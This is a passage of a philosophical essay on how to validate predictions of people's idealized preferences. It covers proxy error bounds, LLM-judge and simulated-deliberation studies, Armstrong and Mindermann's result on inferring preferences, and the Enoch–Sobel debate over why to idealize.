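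The same difficulty affects sources of belief that almost everyone trusts. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) examined attempts to justify the claim that a source of belief is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he argued that for basic sources such as perception and memory, we can justify this claim only with arguments whose premises come from the source itself. For example, we check what we saw by looking again. Alston nevertheless described his results as mostly optimistic.

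So if using disputed standards were enough to discredit the hospital's proxy, it would discredit eyesight as well. That seems a good reason not to treat the complaint as fatal, but eyesight is still easier to check than the proxy. People who disagree about the theory of knowledge still agree about many particular things they see, and they can use those to correct a doubtful observation. They agree much less about what would be good for a particular person, and least of all in the hard cases where a prediction would be most useful.

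### Two predictors and a hundred people

The choice of proxy can determine which of two predictors looks clearly better, as an invented example shows. A hundred people face a yes-or-no decision like Mara's. Researchers obtain each person's verdict after a day of calm reading about the options (proxy I, for information) and again after a year of living with the choice (proxy D, for duration). The two verdicts differ for 35 people. Predictor A matches proxy I for 85 people and proxy D for 60. Predictor B matches proxy I for 62 people and proxy D for 83.

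These totals also determine where the difference comes from. It comes only from cases where I and D disagree, because a predictor matches exactly one of them in those cases and matches both or neither when they agree.

| | I and D agree (65 people) | I and D disagree (35 people) | Total matches with I | Total matches with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | matches both for 55 | matches I for 30, D for 5 | 85 | 60 |
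| Predictor B | matches both for 55 | matches I for 7, D for 28 | 62 | 83 |

The predictors do equally well on the 65 people whose verdict stayed the same, so any difference in their scores comes from the other 35. Researchers can score those 35 only by deciding whether reading or experience is the better guide. Doubling the sample would make the totals more precise, but it would not help researchers decide.

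Such reversals also happen with real data. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied language models that rate the output of other AI systems, for example for toxicity. Developers usually validate such a judge by its agreement with human ratings. But a comment can be ambiguous, and a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one if the form allows only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues compared this with letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable. They found that the judges that look best under the usual approach can be among the worst when ambiguity is taken into account. When five commercial models rated toxicity, the judge selected by the usual approach performed 34% worse than the one selected by the researchers' approach. The researchers measured performance by the standard they recommend,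 which they had to defend by argument.

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) prove that comparing two classifiers against a single human rater can rank them correctly even when comparing them against the majority of a three-person panel reverses the order. They find no justified best practice when a question has an objective answer, nobody has access to it, and an error does the same harm whether the case was easy or hard. They think this combination is uncommon, because answers that nobody can observe usually concern subjective matters, where individual raters' judgments are the standard. Predicting idealized preferences seems to be an exception. Most idealization theories hold that there is a right answer about Mara that her present opinion doesn't determine, and a wrong prediction harms her just as much if everyone found her case difficult.

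### How far a proxy can mislead

For yes-or-no verdicts, we can calculate how often a predictor might be wrong about its real target. Let *e* be the share of people for whom the predictor disagrees with the proxy, *d* the share for whom the proxy disagrees with the target, and *k* the share for whom both disagreements occur.

With only two possible answers, two disagreements cancel out. If the target verdict is yes and the proxy verdict is no, a predictor that disagrees with the proxy has answered yes and is right. So the predictor is wrong about the target only when one disagreement happens without the other, and its true error is (*e* − *k*) + (*d* − *k*), or *e* + *d* − 2*k*. Since *k* cannot be negative, the error is at most *e* + *d*. Since *k* cannot be larger than *e* or *d*, the error is at least the difference between them:

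|*e* − *d*| ≤ true error ≤ *e* + *d*

Suppose the researchers have only proxy I, but the target is the verdict after a year. Predictor A disagrees with I for 15% of people, and I disagrees with the target for 35%, so A's true error is between 20% and 50%. B disagrees with I for 38% of people, so its true error is between 3% and 73%. The actual errors in the table are 40% for A and 17% for B.

Resnick and colleagues describe a similar case. If a proxy is right for 90% of items, a classifier that is always right will score 90% against it. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time can get the same score by copying all of the proxy's mistakes.

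Researchers can narrow the range by assuming something about how the errors overlap. If a predictor's disagreements with the proxy are unrelated to the proxy's own errors, then *k* is *e* × *d*. This gives an error of 39.5% for A, which is almost exactly right, but 46.4% for B, whose true error is 17%. Resnick and colleagues warn that the assumption is generally unsafe, because automated classifiers may use different features from people or process them differently.

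*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses a weaker assumption, that a model is more likely to be right than wrong when the human labels are mistaken. Under this assumption, the model's agreement with those labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. The assumption holds for B, which is right for 28 of the 35 people whom proxy I gets wrong, so its 62% agreement with the proxy understates its accuracy. It does not hold for A, which is right for only 5 of them. But checking the assumption requires knowing which people the proxy gets wrong.

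Researchers do not need to know *d* exactly to rank the predictors, because a rough upper limit on the proxy's error can be enough. If a day's reading gave the wrong verdict for at most 11% of people, A's true error would be at most 15 + 11 = 26%, and B's would be at least 38 − 11 = 27%. A would be better no matter which people the proxy got wrong. At 12%, the order could reverse.

Even a rough limit is hard to justify. In the example, *d* is 35% only because the researchers also observed everyone after a year and treated those verdicts as the target. Researchers can often measure how far two proxies disagree. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, used the same respondents to compare two ways of estimating what a better-informed public would think, one based on statistical modelling and the other on deliberative polling. But to infer how far a proxy is from the idealized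 verdict, researchers also need a claim about which conditions are idealizing, and that claim has to come from an idealization theory.

### What fixed conditions can reveal

Once researchers fix the conditions, predicting what people will say under them is ordinary forecasting, and the predictor can still be badly wrong.

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Organizers surveyed the citizen panel before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% in the second, and 59.2% in the third.

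In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these results with language models. For each of six models, they built 498 agents, giving each the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the first survey. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in groups of six.

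The models did poorly from the start. Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of the agents that took a side favoured resuming, depending on the model. At the end, all six models had a majority for halting, with support for resuming between 31% and 49%. A guess that the panel would stay at 57% would have been closer than every model's prediction.

Whether a model passes can also depend on which stage is checked. After the summaries, support was 61% among Qwen-3.8-flash's agents and 63% among GPT-6-luna's, close enough to the panel's 59.3% for chance to explain the difference. A researcher who checked only this stage might have passed both models. But support had fallen from 89% among Qwen's agents and from 69.5% among GPT-6-luna's, while it had risen in the panel.

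Jang and colleagues also tested whether debate caused the agents to change their positions. They ran the same agents in isolation, where each could see only its own earlier contributions, and support for resuming ended within nine percentage points of where it ended after debate. In another test, they gave agents an argument against their position and varied its stated source. Of the GPT-6-sol agents, 93% changed sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous statement, but only 18% did when it was labeled as another participant's. Every model could correctly report the real outcome when asked directly, so ignorance of it does not explain the failure.

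The study described each person with only five facts, and its three rounds of exchanges were much less than three days with experts and moderators. The organizers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only totals. In the panel, the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, so many people took a side while the overall balance hardly moved. A model that predicted the balance correctly could still have been wrong about most of these people.

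Even so, this is a real failure, and we can recognize it without deciding whether deliberation improves people's opinions. James Fishkin and a sceptic about deliberative polls could agree that these agents did not predict the result of this one. If the agents had succeeded, the two could still have disagreed about whether the panel's final opinions deserved more weight than its first ones.

### Planting the right answers

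Researchers can also test a method on people they have invented. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model meant to learn how people think scarce humanitarian aid should be shared out, by weighing seven ethical criteria. Nowak points out that real preference data has no answer key, so "any model output is a hypothesis". A model that gave confident but meaningless answers might look just like one that had learned something about people's preferences.

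Nowak therefore wrote an answer key before training the model. The key fixed the hidden structure of an artificial population, which had eight moral types, five regional groups and planted biases. Simulated members then produced about 104 million responses through the study's real software. Nowak gave the model the responses but not the key. The model passed all sixteen checks Nowak had set in advance and recovered the population's overall ranking of the seven criteria exactly. It sorted individuals into their moral types less accurately, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

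The simulation is a useful test, because a method that could not recover known preferences should not be trusted with unknown ones. But it tests the method only under the assumptions used to build the simulated population. The simulated people choose by adding up weighted criteria, with some randomness, and real people may not choose this way. The model has not been trained on real data, and the planned study will collect far less data than the simulation did.

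No result of this kind could support an idealization theory, because Nowak decided what the invented people valued. One of the planted biases is a tendency, strong in only a minority, to favour recipients from one's own group. A good instrument will also detect this tendency in real people who have it, but it will not show whether the tendency is a mistake they would correct on reflection or a loyalty they would stand by.

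### Behaviour, preferences and mistakes

That limit has a mathematical counterpart. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an AI system that tries to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. The paper models the person as a *reward function*, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour. All of the person's biases and errors belong to the planner. The system observes only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

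Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

For example, suppose we know everything the man with the petrol would do, including that he would pour the drink away if someone told him what it was. We naturally say that he wants gin and has a false belief. But he would behave the same way if he made no mistakes and valued exactly what he does, which is drinking the mixture while uninformed and pouring it away once told. He would also behave the same way if he valued nothing and acted mechanically, or if his preferences were the reverse of what we think and he reliably acted against them.

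Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out such explanations as needlessly complicated, as scientists usually do. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can calculate the man's behaviour from our ordinary explanation of him, and a short extra instruction then turns that behaviour into the explanation "he values whatever he does". The perverse explanation is therefore never much more complex than the ordinary one, at least in a reasonable programming language. Reversing both the preferences and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

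They also conjecture that the explanations we find sensible are more complex than the simplest ones available. A sensible explanation has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. They argue for the conjecture informally but do not prove it. The result about opposites does not depend on it.

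They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They regard this as an instance of Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result closely parallels the case of idealized preferences in one important way, because it assumes that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation. A comparable predictor would know what Mara would say after a weekend, a month or a year on the farm, both tired and rested, and with or without her brother. If we count her answers as behaviour, the result applies to this predictor too. Even complete knowledge of her answers would not determine which of them were mistakes. More data and better predictors alone would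 therefore not solve the circularity problem.

The parallel is looser in other ways. The theorem allows every conceivable planner, including one that makes people pursue the opposite of what they want. Brandt, Railton and Williams would all reject that planner immediately, and the theorem doesn't show that their theories would remain equally good once their shared assumptions were granted. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that there is a reward function behind the behaviour to be found. But someone who thinks that Mara's good is simply what she would choose after three days with the accounts has nothing left to infer once she has chosen. They still have to explain why those three days should define what is good for her.

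Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the situation is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, which suggests that they share many normative assumptions. But they do not agree on everything. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and the participants disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

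## Enoch's challenge to idealization and the answers to it

If observation cannot show which of Mara's answers are mistakes, somebody has to argue for the conditions under which her answer counts. The man who knows about the petrol is obviously better placed to choose a drink than the man who doesn't, but Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that many philosophers who idealize preferences cannot explain why without giving up their own theory of value.

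He has in mind versions of *response-dependence*, the view that value consists in people's actual or idealized responses. The version most relevant to Mara is subjectivism about well-being, which holds that the farm is good for her because she wants it, or because she would want it under the idealizing conditions. Her verdict then *constitutes* value, meaning that it makes the farm good for her, just as votes make a candidate the winner. On the opposite view, her verdict *tracks* value, meaning that it detects something already there, just as a thermometer detects a fever.

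### The watch and the two heights

A watch tells the time more reliably when its battery is charged or its mechanism is clean, and we compare two heights by eye more accurately in good light and with both objects in full view. Enoch points out that improving these procedures makes sense because the right answer, such as the actual time or which object is taller, does not depend on them.

Now suppose the watch determined the time. Then, as Enoch puts it, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". A flat battery might change the time, but it could not make the watch wrong, so nobody would have this reason to charge it.

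Enoch asks why we should idealize, and what he calls the natural answer is that better conditions make a verdict more reliable. Letting Mara rest before she decides seems to help in this way. Anyone who thinks that her verdict tracks her good can give this answer. But if her verdict constitutes her good, no independent fact about her good makes her rested verdict in August more accurate than her exhausted one in February. A subjectivist who prefers the August verdict needs another reason.

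One possible reason for idealizing is that idealized preferences give the right results in cases like the petrol one, where actual preferences do not. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that they do, but he thinks this is too easy to achieve, because many different theories could match our judgements about cases. We could start from what people want after three cups of tea and add exceptions until the theory fitted, but nobody would take it seriously. A good theory also needs a reason for its conditions other than that they make it fit our judgements.

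Enoch grants that a better fit would be reason enough to choose idealized wants over actual ones if the motives for tying value to people's wants applied equally to both, but he thinks they do not. Railton wants a person's good to suit or engage that person, and Williams wants reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch takes both ideas to be about people as they actually are. In his view, subjectivists begin with actual wants, notice cases like the petrol, and patch the theory to handle them.

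Ordinary practice might supply a better reason. Lewis observed that when we are unsure whether something is good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the result more. Enoch answers with the analogy of an Ideal Prophet. Some believers consult prophets about God's will, and a philosopher might conclude that God's will is whatever an ideal prophet would announce. But the believers consult prophets because they think God already has a will that prophets can discover, and this explains their practice even if there is no God. Similarly, Enoch thinks, people who try to imagine an option fully are trying to detect values they believe are already there, even if that belief is false.

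Enoch accepts that his objection has little force against revisionary theories, whose proponents say that ordinary thought about value is confused and offer idealized preferences as a replacement that serves many of the same purposes. According to Sobel, many prominent idealizers, including Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton, have offered their theories in this spirit, so this is a large concession. Enoch also allows that a theory with a poorly motivated part could still be the most plausible overall if its rivals have worse problems.

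### Why idealize at all, and why in this way

Mark Johnston, Arthur Ripstein and Hallvard Lillehammer had already made the narrower complaint that subjectivists have no good reason to choose one idealization over another. Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, wrote that "there is no way to choose between them" without looking at their results, and that doing so requires an independent standard. Enoch makes the broader claim that subjectivists have no reason to move away from actual wants in the first place.

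A subjectivist who accepted this stronger claim and stopped idealizing would find validation much easier. What Mara wants now would determine what is good for her, and researchers could ask her. The survey about life stories and the Stanford interviews would have had the right kind of answer key. But on this view the petrol might also be good for the man who wants to drink it. Enoch presents subjectivists with this view as one side of a dilemma, without recommending it. They have a natural reason to rely on actual wants, which give absurd results, and no reason of their own to rely on idealized ones.

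The narrower claim bears more directly on the choice of a validation proxy. A hospital can have a good reason to improve on its patients' first answers and still have no reason to prefer giving them a week to think over having them talk to someone who has had the operation. It needs a reason to idealize that also settles which procedure to use, so refuting Enoch would not be enough. If Ripstein is right, the hospital can only choose a procedure by checking which one gives sensible results, and that doesn't help with hard cases.

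### Knowing what the option is like

Sobel replies that the reason to idealize has always been obvious. We give people information and experience so that they understand what an option would really be like. If someone wants a thing only because she has a false picture of it, she in a sense wants the thing as she pictures it. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart may want a happy marriage to him when no such marriage is available. If she knew how the marriage would go and still wanted it, her desire would be for the actual marriage. Sobel takes from Sidgwick the ideal of a "perfect forecast", which includes both the facts about an outcome and how it would feel.

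This reply keeps part of the natural answer. As with the watch, the conditions help with an independent fact, but here the fact is what the marriage would be like. A subjectivist can accept such facts without supposing that the marriage is already good or bad for the woman. Her understanding reflects what the marriage would be like, and what she wants given that understanding constitutes its value for her.

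Sobel also denies that subjectivists have to start from actual wants. Butter pecan ice cream already suits someone who would like it but has never tried it, even though they don't want it yet. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to this. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for them to reject the advice on the grounds that any desire it produced would be alien. Williams held only that reasons must be able to move people, and he wanted to allow that people sometimes fail to respond to reasons they have. A theory that counted every actual want would also include cravings that the person would rather be without, so people could still feel alienated from what it counted as their good.

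This part of the reply is convincing. It is also hard to believe that philosophers chose full information to get the results they wanted, because, as Sobel remarks, someone rigging a theory would hardly choose conditions under which nobody knows what the answers would be.

Sobel mentions another possible rationale for idealizing. If the function of reason is to find out what is true, a desire based on all the facts is more rational, and a subjectivist could give it authority on that ground. Sobel sets this aside because it doesn't match what idealizers have proposed. Neither Williams nor Lewis requires knowing every truth, presumably because many truths don't help show what an option would be like.

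### The ice-cream tasting

Ripstein objected that nobody can choose conditions without looking at the results. Sobel answers with the example of testing which flavour of ice cream a person likes best. The testers might have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure she is about equally hungry for each one. They might also vary the order, in case the taste of toothpaste lingers and affects whichever flavour comes first. They can do all this double-blind, so that neither the taster nor the testers know which flavour is which. None of these precautions depends on a view about which flavour she prefers or ought to prefer.

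Sobel uses the example only to show that such a procedure is possible, not to support subjectivism. Still, it is a good model for researchers who want a validation proxy. They could fix the conditions before anyone gives a verdict, and defend each one by naming the misunderstanding it prevents. For Mara, going through the accounts would correct a vague idea of the debts, and a week's work on the farm in November would correct a picture she formed as a teenager. Someone could judge whether these were good reasons without knowing which way she would decide.

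Researchers could even test some of them. Before the week on the farm, Mara could write down her predictions of how long the days will be, how much of them she will spend alone, and how tired she will be in the evenings. Comparing these predictions with what happens would show how accurate her picture was. Other people in her position could make the same predictions, some after reading the accounts and some without reading them. If those who had read the accounts predicted better, the accounts would be serving their purpose. So there can be ground truth for a person's understanding of an option, even though there is none for the idealized verdict.

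Designing a test blind does not guarantee good conditions, since researchers could decide, without looking at any results, to question everybody on a Tuesday. Sobel (2017) says in *How to be a Subjectivist* that subjectivists need a procedural idealization, such as one that requires accurate forecasts or consistent preferences. A substantive idealization would require people to want what is worth wanting, which already assumes an answer. But a theory that favoured what people want on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin would also avoid assuming that some objects are worthier than others. Sobel rejects such conditions as arbitrary because they do not plausibly bring out what the person really cares about. Similarly, the tasting is a good test because its conditions help the taster notice the flavours, while the blinding only stops the testers from favouring one.

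### Why some desires count

In his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch puts the problem in terms of privilege. Philosophers who tie normative facts to our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and instead privilege some of them. In 2005 he had already raised a similar question about two philosophers who do not, strictly speaking, idealize. Donald Hubin counts only what people actually want for its own sake, and Robert Noggle gives priority to the desires a person identifies with more strongly. Enoch asked why those desires should count and not the others.

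A critic can ask the same about accurate desires. Sobel has shown that they form a natural group, but why should belonging to that group enable a desire to make something good? Someone who thinks that desires track value can answer that an accurate picture of a thing makes a desire more likely to detect its value. Sobel has to say instead that if wanting a thing makes it good for a person, the desire should be for the thing as it actually is, and that a subjectivist who preferred less accurate desires would have much more to explain. This seems a reasonable place for a subjectivist to stop. It won't persuade anyone who doubts that wanting things can make them good, but Enoch's question was whether subjectivists can justify idealizing on their own terms.

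They might also try to do without idealization. On Hubin's view, the man with the bottle wants gin for its own sake, or perhaps the pleasure of drinking it, and petrol will not give him that. His actual desires then explain why he should leave the bottle alone. Regan Reitsma has recently defended a similar position and adds that idealizing can destroy the desires that matter. If the man thought hard enough about dishonest waiters, he might never want to drink in a bar again, and it isn't clear why this should affect what is good for him now.

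Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, suspects that Reitsma's view idealizes after all. Reitsma asks what it would be rationally advisable for the man to do, and Jurjako finds it hard to see what this could mean other than what a better-informed adviser would recommend. The adviser can take the man's present desires into account without making him go through frightening reflections about waiters.

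On Hubin's view, when people are disappointed to get what they thought they wanted, this is a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake, though the disappointment does not make that true. Mara's regret after two winters on the farm would then be evidence about whether she had wanted to farm for its own sake before she left the laboratory. This gives researchers a definite fact to look for, though the farming itself could still have changed what she wants.

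### Normal light

In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2024) answers Enoch by comparing reasons with colours. Some philosophers think the science of vision shows that colour depends on perceivers, even though grass seems green in itself. On a view like this, something is green if an ordinary perceiver would judge it green in normal light. Specifying normal light is still useful, because it lets us say that a green leaf under a red lamp only looks black.

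Jurjako holds that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, when rational, that person would be disposed to do it because of that fact. The condition of rationality allows people to be wrong about their reasons, just as the condition of normal light allows them to be wrong about colours. He offers two ways to defend this view against Enoch. One is to grant that ordinary people believe in independent values but argue that we should revise that belief, as we might for colour. The other is to deny that they clearly believe this, for which he cites surveys of how people think about moral disagreements.

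Critics have questioned both. Attila Tanyi objects that little changes if colours turn out to depend on us, but reasons might lose their authority altogether if they did. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, adds that a revision should not remove the point of the practice it revises. We may need the idea of a moral reason because we want to say that some things matter whatever anyone cares about. Jurjako expects morality to survive, because rules about how to treat one another would still be useful. The worry also seems less serious for Mara's decision, since even people who think cruelty is wrong whatever anyone wants may doubt that the farm is good for her regardless of her own wishes.

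Sun points out that survey respondents who say both sides of a moral disagreement can be right may only mean that an act is permissible in one situation and wrong in another. Jurjako replies that even neutral survey results would help him, because Enoch needs ordinary thought to be committed to independent values.

The comparison with colour answers Enoch better than it answers Ripstein. It shows that conditions can be useful even when responses constitute the facts, because they allow for error, but almost any conditions would do that. If Mara's good were whatever she would say it was on a Tuesday, she could be wrong about it on other days. For colour we can settle on something like daylight, in which people with ordinary vision mostly agree, but there is no equivalent for deciding whether to leave a career.

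Philosophers of colour have considered what counts as an acceptable description of the conditions for judging colours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* presents an account by Crispin Wright that includes a substantiality condition and an independence condition. Roughly, the description must say more than "whatever it takes to judge colours correctly", and whether the described conditions hold must not depend on the object's colour. Both requirements would be useful for validation. The description "when Mara is thinking clearly enough to see what is good for her" fails them, whereas "after reading the accounts and sleeping for eight hours" meets them. Meeting them is not enough, however, because "on a Tuesday" also meets them.

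Kauppinen's *Fittingness and Idealization* offers a reason for idealizing that does not rely on accuracy. He thinks Sobel's reply supports, at best, one aspect of an account of a person's own good and has no prospect of extending to moral or aesthetic value. His alternative comes from David Hume and Adam Smith. When people act on their immediate reactions, they get into what they themselves consider trouble, and his examples include ill health, garish wallpaper and broken marriages. So they learn to discount reactions formed in some circumstances and defer to those formed in others. An ideal point of view is the one that most reliably avoids the trouble, so it varies with the kind of trouble. Avoiding conflict with other people may take impartiality, while looking after one's own long-term interests takes information, foresight and some consistency in what one wants.

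This approach gives evidence a larger role in choosing the conditions. If people who make big decisions while exhausted keep making choices that soon stop satisfying them, that is a reason to let Mara rest, and researchers could test whether this happens. The approach could also support a cooling-off period for someone who fully understands the options. But somebody has to decide what counts as trouble. In the dementia case, the woman who enjoys her garden has no trouble by her present standards, but she does by her earlier ones.

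In the abstract of a talk, Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization both overlook the very different roles it can play in a subjectivist theory. He claims that subjectivism fundamentally requires idealized attitudes, though not idealized in the way most subjectivists think. Someone who agreed could reject Enoch's conclusion and still deny that full information or full experience is the right idealizing condition.

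The idea that idealization has several roles is useful for judging proxies, whether or not Dorsey's conclusion is right. Some conditions help people express what they already value, and others may change what they value. A quiet evening with a good listener might do the first for Mara, while a year on the farm could easily do both. Sobel's reply does not separate these effects.

### What accuracy leaves open

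Sobel's reply clearly supports two kinds of condition. The first is information that improves a person's picture of the options. On this view, one sentence about Lonnie's dehydration would be better than a balanced leaflet. The second is experience, or a good substitute for it.

Duration is less straightforward, because an accurate picture of a long-lasting option has to cover all of it. A flavour that is delightful for one spoonful may be sickly by the end of the tub, and Mara might enjoy a week on the farm but not her tenth year there. This gives her a reason to consider all her years on the farm, but no reason to think for a month if three days are enough to understand them. It also doesn't settle which verdict researchers should use if she understands the farm equally well at forty and at sixty but judges it differently.

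Mood raises a similar problem. Some moods distort judgment, and the accuracy reply explains why Fisher and Rangel's hungry bidders were mistaken, at least if they misjudged how much they would enjoy the food later. Likewise, if Mara is exhausted in February and expects every future year in the laboratory to be as bad as the last, rest may correct her forecast.

But a mood can also change what someone wants without changing what they believe about the options. The taster has to be equally hungry for each flavour, but she can be hungry for both or full for both. Suppose she gives chocolate 9 out of 10 and lemon 6 when she is hungry, but chocolate 4 and lemon 5 when she is full. Chocolate would then win a fair test before dinner but lose one after it, even though she makes no mistake about either flavour. For ice cream, the testers can ask when she will eat it. But Mara would be on the farm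 when hungry, tired, hopeful and bored, so somebody would have to decide how much each state should count.

Researchers can at least find out which problem they have. They could ask Mara to describe life on the farm when she is upset and again when she is calm. If the descriptions differ, one is probably less accurate, and checking them against the facts may show which. If the descriptions match and only her verdict changes, knowing the farm better will not settle which verdict to use.

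What researchers ask people after calming them down also matters. Jurjako uses an example from Michael Smith about a squash player who has lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A calm, rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the angry player walked over, he might hit the opponent, so the calm version should advise him to leave the court politely. Smith concludes that our reasons depend on what our idealized selves would advise us to do, not on what they would do themselves. A proxy based on what rested people say they would do may therefore be wrong about what they should do when they are tired.

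### First kisses

Accuracy also has a limit as an ideal. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Sobel himself published articles doubting that anyone could be accurately acquainted with all the lives open to them. Sobel's example is a person choosing among all the first kisses she might have. To choose well, she would need to know what each would be like. But if she learns this by having them in turn, only one can be a first kiss, and by the twentieth she is no longer learning what that kiss would be like for someone who had never kissed anybody.

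The problem affects anything whose character depends on what came before it. Sobel describes the complaint as one about combining very different lives in a single mind, where knowing one can interfere with appreciating another. Part of what farming would be like for Mara may come from her never having run a farm, and part of what staying in research would be like may come from her never having left. Someone who had fully lived both lives would no longer have either kind of inexperience.

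The ice cream testers dealt with order effects by varying the order of the flavours and having the taster cleanse her palate. Researchers could try something similar by having half of a group spend a year farming and then a year in the laboratory, with the other half doing the reverse. This would show how much the order affects verdicts on average, but not what any one person would think of her second year if the first had never happened, because she cannot undo the effects of the first year before starting the second.

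Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate forecast. This is a serious concession for theories on which one fully informed person compares every possible life. It matters less for ordinary decisions between two or three options, where a person can become much better informed without being perfectly informed. Mara may lose a little of her innocence during a week on the farm, but she would probably also lose several false beliefs.

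Other subjectivists, including Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin, try to avoid the need for one person to appreciate and compare both lives. As Sobel explains such views, we can work out how good a life is from the desires it satisfies and frustrates and how strong they are, and then compare the result with other lives. The farming Mara would have one total and the research Mara another. Checking a prediction would then require comparing the strength of desires between two versions of Mara, one of whom may never exist. That is difficult too, but it does not require anyone to be acquainted with both lives, which is impossible.

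### If value does not depend on verdicts

Realists in this debate think that what is good for a person does not depend on what she or anyone else would say about it. Enoch is a realist about normative truths. Realists can consistently give his natural answer, which is to favour rest, information and experience because these make people better at detecting what is good for them.

A realist can also say that a verdict is wrong even when the person giving it is calm, consistent and fully informed. Rawls imagined someone whose aim in life was to count blades of grass, and Derek Parfit imagined someone who, even after ideal deliberation, had no wish to avoid future agony. Sobel acknowledges that such cases are a problem for subjectivists, who have to accept these people's verdicts or explain why our reaction to them is unreliable. For a realist, the verdicts are mistakes, so an idealization theory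 could in principle fail a test, because its conditions might lead people away from what is good for them.

But carrying out the test would require some access to value that does not depend on the verdicts being tested. We know that charging a watch's battery helps because we can check the watch against other clocks and the sun. In Mara's case, her verdicts when tired, when rested and after a year all differ, and the realist has nothing independent to check them against. Outside easy cases such as the petrol, realism explains why we would want better conditions but not which conditions are better.

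Evolution also gives us a reason to doubt that our verdicts detect independent values at all. It shaped our dispositions to form beliefs about value, and it would have favoured useful beliefs whether or not they were true. Sun points out that this challenges our justification for such beliefs but does not show that independent values do not exist. He thinks some realists have an answer. If being wrong were the same property as causing unnecessary harm, recognizing the harm could be part of why someone who watched a child being tortured believed it was wrong. Similarly, if Mara's good were a natural fact such as her health, doctors could help measure it. But a realist would first have to show that her good is her health, and such a theory would be as open to dispute as the idealization theories.

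Enoch's own argument for independent normative truths is that we cannot do without them when we deliberate. *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* (Lenman 2014) criticizes this argument. If it is right, it gives Mara grounds to believe that there is a truth about what she should do, but no grounds for judging whether she will find it more easily in February or in August.

Realists still need to know what Mara cares about. Jurjako finds it puzzling that independent truths should fit the concerns of particular people so well. Sun had given the example that he has a reason to call his mother when she is expecting a call, but not when she is asleep. Sun says that a realist can treat the reason as a necessary truth about a situation, while the situation varies. Jurjako answers that Sun has the reason because he cares about his mother. Whichever of them is right, a predictor that left out Mara's love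 of fieldwork would miss something important, because a realist can count that love as a fact of her situation and a subjectivist can count it as a source of her good.

### Predicting a verdict that makes something good

Even if Mara's verdict constitutes her good, a predictor can be right or wrong about that verdict before she gives it. Elections are similar. The votes constitute the winner's victory rather than detect one that already exists, but forecasters can still be right or wrong about the result, and better polls help them. The distinction between tracking and constituting concerns how the verdict relates to value, and a predictor has to track the verdict in either case.

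Enoch's natural answer therefore applies to predictors even if subjectivism is true. What Mara would say under given conditions doesn't depend on the predictor's output, so there is a good reason to improve the predictor, for example by giving it more of her letters. The exception is a predictor that influences her. If she hears its forecast and simply accepts it, the predictor starts to resemble the watch that determines the time.

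The theories differ on how much a correct prediction is worth. Suppose that a predictor is right about the idealized verdicts of 90 people out of 100, each facing a yes-or-no decision. If idealized verdicts constitute people's good, the predictor is right about what is good for those 90 people. A realist might think that even idealized verdicts are wrong for 20 of the 100. By the earlier formula, the same predictor, with the same accuracy about the verdicts, would then be wrong about what is good for between 10 and 30 people, depending on how many of its errors fall among those 20.

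There must also be a fact for the prediction to match. If nobody could be fully acquainted with every first kiss, there may be no fact about which one a fully acquainted person would choose, and no amount of data would help a predictor. There is much more likely to be a fact about what Mara would say after reading the accounts, working on the farm for a week and sleeping well.

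## Letting the person's own standards choose the conditions

Sobel's reply gives Mara reasons to read the accounts and spend a week on the farm, but it doesn't settle how long she should think or which of her moods should count. Perhaps Mara can settle this herself by saying which conditions she would trust, and researchers could then ask for her verdict under those. This would weaken the objection that validation proxies impose somebody else's theory on her.

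### Rosati's two tiers

Connie Rosati developed a proposal of this kind in 1996 as a version of internalism about a person's good. Internalists hold, roughly, that something is good for a person only if she can respond to it favourably. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, calls Rosati's version the most influential alternative to her own.

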